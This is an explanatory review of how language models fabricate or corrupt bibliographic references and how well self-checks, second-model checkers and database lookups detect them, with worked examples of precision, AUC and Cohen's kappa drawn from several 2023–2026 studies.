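# Using one language model to find fabricated references written by another

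## What fabricated references are and how they can be checked

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next, given the words so far, and picking one. People use these models to draft essays, literature reviews and reports, and often ask them to include references, which give a work's authors, its title, and where and when it appeared. Some of the references the models produce are fabricated, meaning that they describe works nobody wrote. One proposed remedy is to have a second model look for them.

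Chatbots have fabricated references since about the time they came into public use. In 2023, Alkaissi and McFarlane reported that ChatGPT had given them five references on a medical topic, none of which had the title of a real paper. Walters and Wilder made the first systematic count that year, using models that are now several generations old. They found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were entirely fabricated, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

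### How a model composes a reference

A language model without search can't look references up. It writes each one piece by piece, each piece likely given the ones before it, using what it retains from the reference lists, abstracts and web pages it was trained on. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model answered with a 2010 article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", which it attributed to Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora and placed in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*.

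No such article exists, but most of its parts are real. An earlier version of the study, Niimi's *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), lists the likely originals. Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan published together on emotion and product design. Fader, Hardie and Lee wrote a paper whose title begins "RFM and CLV: Using" and continues with iso-value curves. The journal is also real. GPT-4.1 kept the two surnames, got both first initials wrong, wrote a new ending for the title and added volume and page numbers in the right format. Each step is plausible given the previous one, but the procedure never checks whether the parts were published together.

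The accuracy of a generated reference depends heavily on how often the reference appeared in the model's training data. Niimi had GPT-4.1 produce 100 references on twenty computer-science topics and checked them by hand in Google Scholar. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but contained errors, and 17 matched nothing. Niimi used citation counts as a proxy for frequency in the training data and found that the match between generated and true entries rose with the logarithm of the count (r = 0.75). Niimi estimates that the model begins to shift from composing entries to recalling them at around 90 citations, and above roughly 1,250 it reproduced them almost word for word. Titles and first authors became accurate at the lowest citation counts, co-authors and journal names became accurate only at about a thousand, and the accuracy of the year was unrelated to the count. These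 thresholds come from one model, one discipline and a small sample, so the order in which the fields become accurate is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a two-part explanation of why a model answers even when its recall fails. First, some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which a model could work them out. They show that after its first stage of training, a model should get such facts wrong at least about as often as the share of them that occurred only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The page numbers of a little-cited paper look like the same sort of fact. Second, most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability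 *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who tune models for high scores tune them to guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

A fabricated reference looks right because references follow a rigid template that a model reproduces easily, and because the parts a reader is most likely to recognise, such as a surname or a journal, are often real. Fabrication does leave some faint traces. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, an audit covered below, Naser (2026) found that references without a database match listed slightly fewer authors (1.81 against 2.07 on average) and used "et al." far less often (5% against 22%). These differences emerge across tens of thousands of entries, so they are little help in judging a single reference.

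### Fabricated and corrupted references

The RFM article is a fabricated reference. A corrupted reference, by contrast, points to a real work but gets some of its details wrong. Niimi's sample contains a clear case. GPT-4.1 cited "Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention", a real 2022 paper, and correctly named X. Ma as first author. But it listed four co-authors instead of seven, and only one of their surnames, He, matches a real co-author, with the wrong initial. It also got the venue, volume and pages wrong.

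A reader can find the paper by searching for the Mega title and quickly correct the entry. The RFM entry can't be corrected by searching, and any claim that relied on it has lost its support. The two also pose different problems for a checker, which may well accept a corrupted reference because it recognises the title.

Even generated references that identify a real paper are often corrupted. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined references that named a real paper and carried an identifier leading to it. The journal was correct in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. The usual error, as in the Mega entry, was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors.

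Some references are hard to classify as either fabricated or inaccurate. GPT-4.1 also produced "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", attributed to Ian Goodfellow and several of his actual co-authors. Goodfellow's team published two well-known papers with similar titles, but none with this title. Niimi scored the entry as a damaged version of the team's 2020 article, whereas a program that compares only titles would flag it as fabricated.

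### How often current models do it

Three large audits from 2026 give the current picture, and their ranges are so wide that the designs need some attention.

Naser gave the same prompts to ten models from seven developers, on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. A program extracted 69,557 references from the answers and searched for each in three large bibliographic databases, Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. The share without a firm match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These references are better described as unmatched than fabricated, because 58.3% of them only just missed the cut-off for a match. Naser had a model with web search check 75 of these borderline references, and 71 turned out to be real. With a looser cut-off, the unmatched share ranges from 9.3% to 23.8%.

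Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science. They requested 375,440 references and extracted 331,809 from the answers. Their program searched for a published work with a nearly identical title and found none for half of the references. The share without a match ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. They checked 400 of the rejected references by hand and found that 392 were bad, so their figures seem closer to a true count of fabrications than Naser's. Switching on web search in some runs had no consistent effect, but Xu and colleagues caution that the third-party service they used may not have activated the vendors' full search tools.

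The most recent of the three is the biomedical study by Topaz and colleagues, from September 2026. They took 69 passages from published papers, blanked out one reference in each, and asked 26 models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply it. Of 24,518 usable answers, 55.4% gave a title that appeared in none of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. Ministral 3B, a very small model, had the highest rate, 98.4%. The study's design may push all the rates up, because in 50 of the 69 passages the blanked reference was itself a known fabrication from the published literature, so there may have been no fitting paper to find.

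Part of the spread comes from mixing small and large models, but the same model also scores differently from one audit to the next. Naser's audit found 28.9% of DeepSeek-V3.1's references unmatched, while Xu and colleagues found 14.2%. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was instead higher in the Xu audit, at 45.8% compared with 33.5% in Naser's. Several factors other than the choice of model seem to affect these rates.

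The rate of fabricated references varies by topic. Naser found a pooled rate of 26.6% for artificial intelligence, where many papers are freely available online, and 50.1% for structural engineering, which publishes mainly in subscription journals. Even within computer science, Xu and colleagues found average rates ranging from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries.

Recency matters at least as much. In the same data, 27.6% of the references dated 2000 were bad, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. A model cannot recall papers that appeared after its training ended. Niimi's results suggest that recall also requires repeated mentions of a paper, and papers published just before training ended have had little time to be mentioned.

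The wording of a request can push a model into this weak region. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) gave four older models 144 questions with and without a required range of publication years, typically the last five. With the range, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that they could confirm fell from 38.1% to 11.9%. Nearly every reference still carried a date inside the range, so at a glance the model would have seemed to follow instructions. Naser found a milder version of this effect, with 74.1% of references unmatched when prompts asked for recent work and 55.0% when they asked for classic work. Both figures are well above the 41.7% for the whole audit, possibly because the audit also included prompts that gave the model a list of real papers to choose from. If so, the headline range understates how often these models fail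 when they rely only on memory.

Finally, the rate depends on what the investigators count. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, collected 300 references on neurocritical care from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 and had two specialists grade each one. Of these references, 55.0% contained some error, but only 28.3% described a work that did not exist. The treatment of borderline cases also affects the rate. Zhao and colleagues classed between 36% and 61% of references as "unresolved". They inspected 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabrications, whereas nearly all of Naser's borderline cases were real.

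A single fabrication rate for "language models" is therefore close to meaningless. Anyone planning a check needs the rate for a particular model on a particular kind of request. Judging by the audits, recent models working from memory still fabricate often enough that somebody has to check their references. References from systems with web search need checking too, since *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports fabrications from such systems.

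### Three ways to check

A person can check a model's references by asking the same model whether the works exist, asking a different model, or looking the works up.

Going back to the generator, the model that wrote the list, is a self-check. It is cheap and needs no other system. There is also a theoretical reason to hope that it works, because judging a statement is in one sense easier than producing a true one. Kalai and colleagues prove that a newly trained model's rate of producing errors is, roughly, at least twice its rate of misjudging whether a given statement is valid:

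error rate when writing ≳ 2 × error rate when judging

However, the proof assumes a test in which half the statements are true and the rest are drawn evenly from all plausible falsehoods. It also assumes that the model accepts any statement to which it assigns a high enough probability. A list of the generator's own fabrications is a much harder test, because the model already assigned those falsehoods enough probability to write them, so the result gives little reason to trust self-checks.

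In a cross-model check, a different model, the checker, judges whether the generator's references are real. If it can't search, it has to rely on memory, just as the generator would when checking its own references. A checker with different training data may assign a low probability to a combination of details that the generator rated as likely, and a larger checker may recall papers that the generator could not. But developers train their models on much the same public text, so a real paper with only a dozen citations may be unfamiliar to both models. A checker that treats unfamiliarity as evidence of fabrication will flag that paper.

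Looking a work up compares the reference with a record outside any model. A person can do this with a search engine, a program can query Crossref, or a checker model can search before giving its verdict (a check with lookup). Databases have gaps, so a work missing from an index may still exist. Topaz and colleagues define "fabricated" as absent from their four indexes after manual review, and concede that this could include real but unindexed titles. A model connected to a database can also still garble an entry while processing the search results, as *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out. Researchers usually grade the other two checks against database lookups, so errors in the lookups can make those grades wrong.

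### Measuring a checker

Suppose a checker goes through 200 references, 40 of them fabricated, and flags those it judges to be fake. These counts are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Real | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 48 | 152 | 200 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of fabricated references that the checker flags, such as 32 of 40, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of real references that it flags, such as 16 of 160, or 10%. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a checker that flags every reference has a detection rate of 100%.

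Precision is the share of flagged references that are truly bad, here 32 of 48, or 67%. It is the number that matters to a person with a flagged entry in front of them, and it depends on more than the checker. It also depends on the base rate, the share of bad references in the material, which is 40 of 200 or 20% in the table. With detection rate *d*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

precision = *d·b* / (*d·b* + *f*·(1 − *b*))

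If the same checker is given 1,000 references of which only 10 are fabricated, it flags 8 of those 10 and 99 of the 990 real ones. Its precision drops to 8 in 107, about 7%, although the checker has not changed.

Some studies count corrupted references in such a table as bad and others count them as real, and this choice changes every figure. In the sample that Seifi and Seyfi graded, the base rate is 28.3% if only fabrications count as bad and 55.0% if all errors do. A checker that flagged exactly the 85 fabricated entries there would have a detection rate of 100% by the first count and 52% by the second.

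## How a model checks its own references

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested self-checks on book and article titles from computer science. They reasoned that a model which cites a work should also have other information about it, such as who wrote it, so asking the model about the work might expose a fabrication without any search. The models they tested are now several generations old and the error rates are out of date, but the two kinds of question they compared are still the basic options for a self-check.

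### Asking whether the work exists

Agrawal and colleagues used three wordings of the direct question, a yes-or-no question about whether a reference exists. The plain wording gives no context. Another adds that a language model or assistant produced the reference, because some chat models lean strongly towards one answer without context. The longest also includes the other titles from the same generated list, for comparison.

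A single answer carries little information, because a model that would answer "yes" 60% of the time and one that would do so 99% of the time will usually both answer "yes". Agrawal and colleagues therefore asked each question ten times at temperature 1, a setting at which the model picks its words at random according to the probabilities it has computed. The score is the share of the ten answers that contain "yes", so seven yeses give a score of 0.7. Blank or unusable answers count as "no". The researchers used the scores only to rank titles from more to less likely to exist, and did not assume that a title scoring 0.7 has a 70% chance of being real.

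### Asking who wrote it

An indirect question asks the model to name the work's authors. The idea comes from police interviewing, where detectives question witnesses separately and ask them to describe what they saw. Witnesses who have made up a story can easily agree that the suspect held a gun but will struggle to describe the gun in the same way.

Agrawal and colleagues put the author question to the same model in three separate sessions. Within one conversation the answers would agree too often, as the first version of the paper points out. The model then received the answers two at a time and estimated how far the names overlapped, from 0 to 100%. The researchers had first tried ordinary text matching, which coped badly with variant spellings of names. An answer that was not a list of authors, such as a statement that the model could not find the work, counted as zero overlap. With *o*₁₂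 as the overlap between the first and second answers, and so on:

indirect score = (*o*₁₂ + *o*₁₃ + *o*₂₃) / 3

The paper's example is the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". When asked directly whether the paper exists, the model outputs "yes". When asked for the authors, it lists Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein in one session; Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in another; and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in a third. No name appears twice, so the indirect score is 0 and the title looks fabricated despite the "yes". If two sessions had agreed completely and the third had shared no names with them, the score would have been 0.33.

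The indirect score measures only agreement. A model that named the same wrong authors three times would score a perfect 1.

### The 2023 experiment

Agrawal and colleagues drew 200 topics at random from the 543 in a standard classification of computing research. They asked each of six models for five existing references on every topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. The models were GPT-4, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-3 and three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. A title counted as fabricated if a Bing search for its exact wording returned no results. Because the models gave only titles, the experiment has little bearing on corrupted references.

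A score becomes a verdict only when somebody chooses a cut-off below which to flag a title. A higher cut-off raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Researchers often summarise performance over all possible cut-offs with the area under the curve, or AUC, named after the graph that plots one rate against the other. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen fabricated one, with a tie counting as half:

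AUC = P(real > fabricated) + ½ · P(real = fabricated)

A checker that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

With GPT-4, the direct question scored 0.887 and the indirect question 0.878, a difference too small to matter. Among the other models, the best method varied.

| Model | Fabricated titles | Best single method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | Direct (plain wording) and indirect, about equal |
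| ChatGPT | 59.6% | Indirect |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.7% | Direct, stating that a model wrote the title |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% | Direct, stating that a model wrote the title |

Even the best method worked poorly for GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama models, and it worked worst for Llama 2 7B. Self-checking seems to need a model that has retained a good deal about the literature.

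Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the highest AUC for every model. This makes sense if the two questions fail on different titles. A model can answer "yes" to a fabricated but bland survey title while giving inconsistent answers about who wrote it, and it may correctly identify a real title but fail to name its authors.

The paper's appendix lists the indirect scores of 120 randomly chosen titles, 60 for each of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Of each 60, Bing labelled 30 fabricated and 30 real. Counting these scores shows the effect of the cut-off.

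| Model | Flag a title if its score is | Fabricated titles flagged | Real titles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 26 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| GPT-4 | below 0.5 | 27 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 23 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| ChatGPT | below 0.5 | 29 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

For GPT-4, the stricter standard catches one more fabrication and wrongly flags seven more real works. In this sample, the indirect score has an AUC of about 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.81 for ChatGPT. Both values are rough, and GPT-4's is somewhat higher than the 0.878 for its full set. If GPT-4 flagged only titles that scored 0 and the sample's rates held for all 1,000 titles, about 92% of its flags would be correct. That percentage depends heavily on the base rate, because nearly half of GPT-4's titles were fabricated.

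Each model judged only the titles it had written and compared its own author lists, so the six models took six different tests. GPT-4's higher AUC may mean that it was a better judge, or that its fabrications were easier to tell from its real references. The experiment also can't show how well GPT-4 and Llama would have judged each other's titles.

The full procedure requires thirty direct questions, three indirect ones and three comparisons of author lists for each title. Agrawal and colleagues spent $412 on model access and searches, and they called their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive". They acknowledged that anyone who only wants to find fabrications would do better with a publication index. They wanted to learn what a model retains about the references it invents.

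### Why a generator can reject its own titles

A model can reject a title it has just written because checking a title has different requirements from writing one. When the model wrote the list, a title only had to be likely given the topic. "Quantum Computing: A Primer for Understanding and Implementation", one of GPT-4's fabrications, is a very likely title.

Asking the model who wrote a book tests a different association, the one between the book and its authors. If the training text often mentioned them together, one set of names takes most of the probability, and the model gives those names in nearly every session. If the book does not exist, the probability spreads over many researchers in the field, and the answers vary between sessions. The model writes a neat list of names in both cases, so the question must be asked several times to tell them apart.

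Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The instruction didn't stop the model from guessing, but anyone who compared the three answers would see that it had guessed.

Agrawal and colleagues concluded that fabrication may stem partly from how models generate text, because a model that can identify its own fabrications has already learned enough to avoid some of them. More recent work supports this. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who had written 9,108 real papers from eight fields. For papers with at most two citations, the models almost never gave the right names. When GPT-4o instead had to pick the right author list from four options, it scored 79% on those same papers, on a scale where guessing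 scores 0. Zhong and colleagues infer that the model has stored more about the authors than it can retrieve when it has to name them unaided.

The researchers also examined the internal state of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, just before each began its answer. They could predict about 60% of the variation in the papers' citation counts (on a logarithmic scale) from that state, compared with 13% from the wording of the titles alone. The state therefore contains some information about how well known a paper is before the model writes the first name. When the researchers suppressed this information, the models made more mistakes on papers that they otherwise attributed correctly.

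The multiple-choice result probably overstates how well a self-check could work. One of the four author lists was always right, but no list would be right for a fabricated title. GPT-4o may also have picked names it associates with a topic without recalling the paper. Its accuracy fell when the researchers put a real collaborator of the first author into the wrong lists, although it stayed far above chance. When a title is fabricated, these associations are harmful because they lead the model to plausible names for a paper that doesn't exist.

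### Fabrications that pass

Agrawal and colleagues found several such cases. GPT-4 invented "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and in all three sessions attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization" was attributed in two of three sessions to John W. Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*. In the appendix sample, one fabricated title from each model got a perfect indirect score. GPT-4's was "Enterprise Modeling: Tackling Business Challenges with the 4EM Approach", which closely resembles a real book on the same method.

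Some of these entries are arguably corrupted references to the real books, and Agrawal and colleagues concede that a title that extends or shortens a real one is hard to classify. But "Digital Decisions: The Intersection of e-Government and American Federalism" scored 0.78 even though the researchers could find no similar title. Direct questions are also weak on generic titles of the form "A survey on X", which sound real for almost any X.

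Training may also teach a model to repeat its own inventions. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning in which a model writes out its reasoning and is rewarded only for a correct final answer. The reward reinforces all the reasoning that led to the answer, including any false statements. They extracted such statements from six open models and turned them into multiple-choice questions with the false statement as one option. The models chose a false statement 4.83 percentage points more often, on average, after the training step that rewarded it. For false statements on questions outside the training set, the change was 0.17 points. The models memorised even statements they had retracted in the same chain of reasoning.

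Atmakuru and Goyal studied general knowledge, and the average effect is modest. But if the effect extends to references, it would especially weaken the indirect check, which relies on a model's inventions changing from one session to the next. The models also became less likely to decline to answer questions about the memorised falsehoods.

### Real works that fail

A real but obscure work can look just like a fabrication. Two of the 30 real titles sampled from GPT-4 got an indirect score of 0, including "High-Level Synthesis for Real-time Digital Signal Processing". So did eight of the 30 from ChatGPT, including "Thermal management of electric vehicle battery systems". The models had produced these titles correctly but couldn't name the authors consistently.

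Zhong and colleagues show how far this problem could extend in newer models. Their main error rate is the share of names across the true and generated author lists that appear on only one list. For papers with at most two citations, it exceeded 98% in all three models. Even for the most cited papers, it was about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most papers are closer to the rarely cited end, since the median paper among the 1.92 million they sampled from had seven citations.

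They asked for each author list without telling the model it could decline, and measured whether the names were right, not whether they stayed the same across sessions. Still, a model that has to guess will often guess differently the next time, so an indirect self-check would probably flag many obscure papers.

The danger is smaller when a model checks only its own output. A model working from memory can name a real paper only if it has retained something about that paper, so the real papers it cites are likely to be better known than papers drawn at random. This doesn't apply to references that a person has added from elsewhere.

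Author lists are also a noisy test, even for papers that the model partly remembers. When GPT-4o got at least one author right, it still missed the first author in 42% of cases and the tenth in 71%. The models also padded short lists, giving an average of 2.5 names for single-author papers, 2.3 of them invented. A model that always recalled the one true author but added different invented names each time would get a low overlap score for a real paper. Comparing only the first authors might reduce this problem, but it would also let a fabrication pass more easily when the model always attaches the same famous name to it.

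The 2023 experiment may also have been a favourable case, because it covered only computing. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, computer science and physics had the lowest error rates, while chemistry and materials science had the highest.

Agrawal and colleagues considered it worse to accept a fabricated reference than to flag a real one. That judgment is reasonable when somebody will look up every flagged entry, but less so when a program deletes flagged entries, because the self-check would then tend to remove little-cited papers.

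### Self-checks since 2023

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the whole 2023 experiment with current models. The study by Zhong and colleagues is the closest recent test of the author question, but it contains no fabricated titles, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate. Its results do suggest that models still have difficulty with obscure papers.

*What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models wrote true and false statements about films and other subjects, not references, and then judged them. Each model was almost always among the two best judges of its own statements, but none was perfect. The models wrote their false statements on purpose, which presumably makes them easier to recognise than accidental fabrications, so the result is probably close to a best case for a model checking its own references.

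Comparing repeated answers has become a common baseline for detecting other factual errors. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a version in which a model gives its most likely answer and then several randomly drawn ones. The model keeps the first answer if at least half of the others agree with it, and otherwise declines to answer. The instructions for comparing the answers are to ignore factual correctness, so a falsehood that the model repeats will pass, as it would with the author question.

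More sessions with the same model can't remove that blind spot. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of detection methods, describes a technique called SAC3 that rephrases the question and compares different models' answers to catch errors that one model makes consistently. Hamidieh, who spoke to MIT News about a related method in 2026, made the same argument. ChatGPT may give the same wrong answer repeatedly, but a different answer from Claude or Gemini gives the user a reason to doubt it.

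## Do the second model and the self-check agree?

No published study seems to have directly tested whether a second model agrees with the generator's self-check. A good test would have one model write references while trying to cite real works, then have that model and a different one judge each reference. The researchers would look up every work and count how often each model was right when the two disagreed. The 2023 experiment in *Do Language Models Know When They’re Hallucinating References?* doesn't allow this comparison because each model judged only its own titles.

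The evidence is therefore indirect. In the closest experiment, GPT-5.1 and two other models judged fabrications that GPT-5.1 had written on request. Other studies measure how often checkers agree about references that none of them wrote.

### Measuring agreement

Two checks agree on a reference when both flag it or both pass it. The raw share of agreement can mislead, because two checks that each pass most references will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

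κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of references on which the two checks agree. *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each flagged as many references as it does now but picked them at random. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose a self-check and a second model each judge the same 100 references, 40 of them fabricated. The counts are invented.

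| | Fabricated | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Only the self-check flags | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Only the second model flags | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Neither flags | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The checks agree on 21 + 52 = 73 of the 100 references, so *p*ₒ is 0.73. The self-check flags 26 references and the second model flags 43. If each flagged references at random at its own rate, both would flag a given reference with probability 0.26 × 0.43 and both would pass it with probability 0.74 × 0.57. These add up to a *p*ₑ of about 0.53, so kappa is about 0.42.

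The second model is right about 19 of the 27 references on which the checks differ. It caught 16 fabrications that the self-check missed, and it correctly passed 3 real works that the self-check flagged. Kappa doesn't measure which check is right, because it is calculated only from the right-hand column. It would still be 0.42 if 14 of the 52 references that neither check flagged were fabricated, instead of 4.

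Some of the agreement comes from both checks being right. If each kept its detection rate and false-positive rate but their mistakes were unrelated, they would still agree on about 67 references, with a kappa of 0.29, because both tend to flag fabrications and pass real works. A moderate kappa is therefore poor evidence of shared bias. A second model that copied the self-check's verdicts exactly would have a kappa of 1 and add no information.

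The table also gives the results of combining the two verdicts.

| Rule for flagging | Fabrications caught | Real works flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Self-check flags | 20 of 40 | 6 of 60 |
| Second model flags | 34 of 40 | 9 of 60 |
| Either flags | 36 of 40 | 12 of 60 |
| Both flag | 18 of 40 | 3 of 60 |

Adding the self-check to the second model under the "either" rule catches two more fabrications and wrongly flags three more real works. Requiring both flags wrongly flags fewer real works but misses more than half the fabrications.

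Both checks missed the same four fabrications, so no sensible combination of their verdicts will catch those four. If the misses were unrelated, both checks would miss *F* · *m*₁ · *m*₂ fabrications on average, where *F* is the number of fabrications and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates. Here that is 40 × 0.5 × 0.15 = 3. The overlap could be as high as 6, if the self-check missed everything the second model missed. This overlap matters more than kappa to anyone who is mainly worried about missing fabrications.

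Kappa can also be low when nearly all the material is bad, even if two checks often agree. If each check flags 95 of 100 references and they agree on 92, their kappa is only about 0.16, because they would agree on 90 or 91 by chance. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a study of how models handle Persian idioms and proverbs, found this with one generator's output. A model judge and human judges agreed moderately often but had a very low kappa, because both labelled most of the expressions as invented. Kappa from such material is hard to interpret without the raw agreement.

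### GPT-5.1 and its own fabrications

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a set of 2,526 reference entries, mostly from machine learning, for testing reference checkers. Its main public part has 513 real entries and 606 bad ones, some fabricated and some corrupted. The researchers made most of the bad entries by altering real ones according to fixed rules, such as swapping in another paper's authors. They produced another 90 by asking a language model, almost always GPT-5.1, for a plausible but fictional reference from a given conference and range of years. They discarded entries that came too close to a real paper.

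They then gave the entries to a range of models, one at a time and without search. For three of the models, they report detection rates by where the bad entries came from.

| Checker | Model-written fabrications flagged | Rule-altered entries flagged | Real works flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.6% | 84.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.0% | 86.6% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.2% | 93.7% | 70.2% |

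If anything, GPT-5.1 judged its own references better than the two outside models did, though still not well. The outside models caught more of its fabrications, but only by about six entries out of 90, which could easily be chance, and they raised many more false alarms. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 72% of the fabrications and 70% of the real works, so its flags were almost uninformative here. The gap between the two rates was about 20 points for Qwen and 25 points for GPT-5.1.

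The table also allows a rough test of whether GPT-5.1 has a blind spot for its own fabrications. If it does, its detection rate should fall further than the other models' between the rule-altered entries and the ones it wrote. Its rate fell by 19 points, compared with 14 for Qwen and 22 for DeepSeek. The model-written entries seem to be harder for all three models, probably because they lack the mismatched details that mechanical alteration leaves. Kim and colleagues caution that the comparison can't separate this general difficulty from a smaller effect of the generator recognising its own work.

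The experiment still differs from an ordinary self-check because GPT-5.1 invented these entries on request, whereas fabrications in a literature review arise when a model attempts to name real papers. The published breakdown also gives only totals for each model, not paired verdicts on the 90 entries, so readers can't calculate a kappa or count how often each model was right when the two disagreed.

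A later audit of the labels found that 23 of the entries GPT-5.1 had supposedly invented were real papers. The model had apparently reproduced them when asked for fictional ones, and it flagged 10 of the 23 as fabricated when it judged them. The audit found four more mislabelled papers elsewhere in the set. Of the 27, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 19 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 8, although the two come from the same developer and have nearly identical overall scores. The researchers' database searches had already missed these papers, so they are probably more obscure than most.

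The idioms study has a similar design, with human labels as the standard. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both judged expressions from several generators, including GPT-4.1 itself. Gemini's verdicts were closer to the human labels for almost every generator. GPT-4.1 was fairly reliable on its own output and on Claude's, but much less reliable on output from weaker models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma. So the generator's quality seems to have mattered more than whether it was also the judge. GPT-4.1's typical mistake was to treat a nonexistent expression as a real one with errors. A reference checker makes the same mistake when it treats a fabricated reference as a corrupted real one.

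### Older ChatGPT references under newer checkers

Kim and colleagues also tested references that ChatGPT had presented as real. They took the journal-article references from the 2023 collection by Walters and Wilder, who had checked every reference by hand, and gave them to four newer models working without search. Of the 341 references, 172 were real and essentially correct, 139 were fabricated and 30 were corrupted.

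| Checker | Fabricated references flagged | Correct references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 86.0% |

None of these is a self-check, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the references. But GPT-5.1 descends from both, so it might have missed fabrications that a model from another family would catch. It caught as many as Sonnet did, but raised about five times as many false alarms.

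Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B would disagree on most of these references, and each would be right about half the time, simply because Gemini passes nearly everything and Qwen flags nearly everything. A user who saw only the disagreement might conclude that the references were difficult to judge.

How well a checker does also depends on the generator. Sonnet caught 94% of the bad references from GPT-3.5 but 58% of those from GPT-4, which fabricated less often but more often got the details of real papers wrong. Three of the four checkers missed at least three-quarters of the references that paired a real article with the wrong authors, though there were only 12 of these. The fourth, Qwen, caught most of them, but it flagged nearly everything. Agreement between two checkers on a weak generator's references may therefore be a poor guide to how they would do on a stronger generator's.

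### How often different checkers agree

Kim and colleagues calculated kappa for each of the 66 possible pairs among twelve models that judged all 1,119 entries in the main public set. The values run from 0.15, for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 0.77, for two versions of Qwen3. People who can look a title up disagree far less about whether it exists than these models did working from memory. When Agrawal and colleagues had four computer scientists label 100 of GPT-4's titles with the help of web searches, every pair had a kappa of at least 0.96.

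Models from the same developer agree more than models from different developers. Averaging the published kappas gives 0.65 for the five same-developer pairs and 0.42 for the other 61. GPT-5.1, for example, has its highest kappa with GPT-5.4 (0.64) and its lowest with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.33). This is a reason to choose a checker from a different developer than the model that wrote the references.

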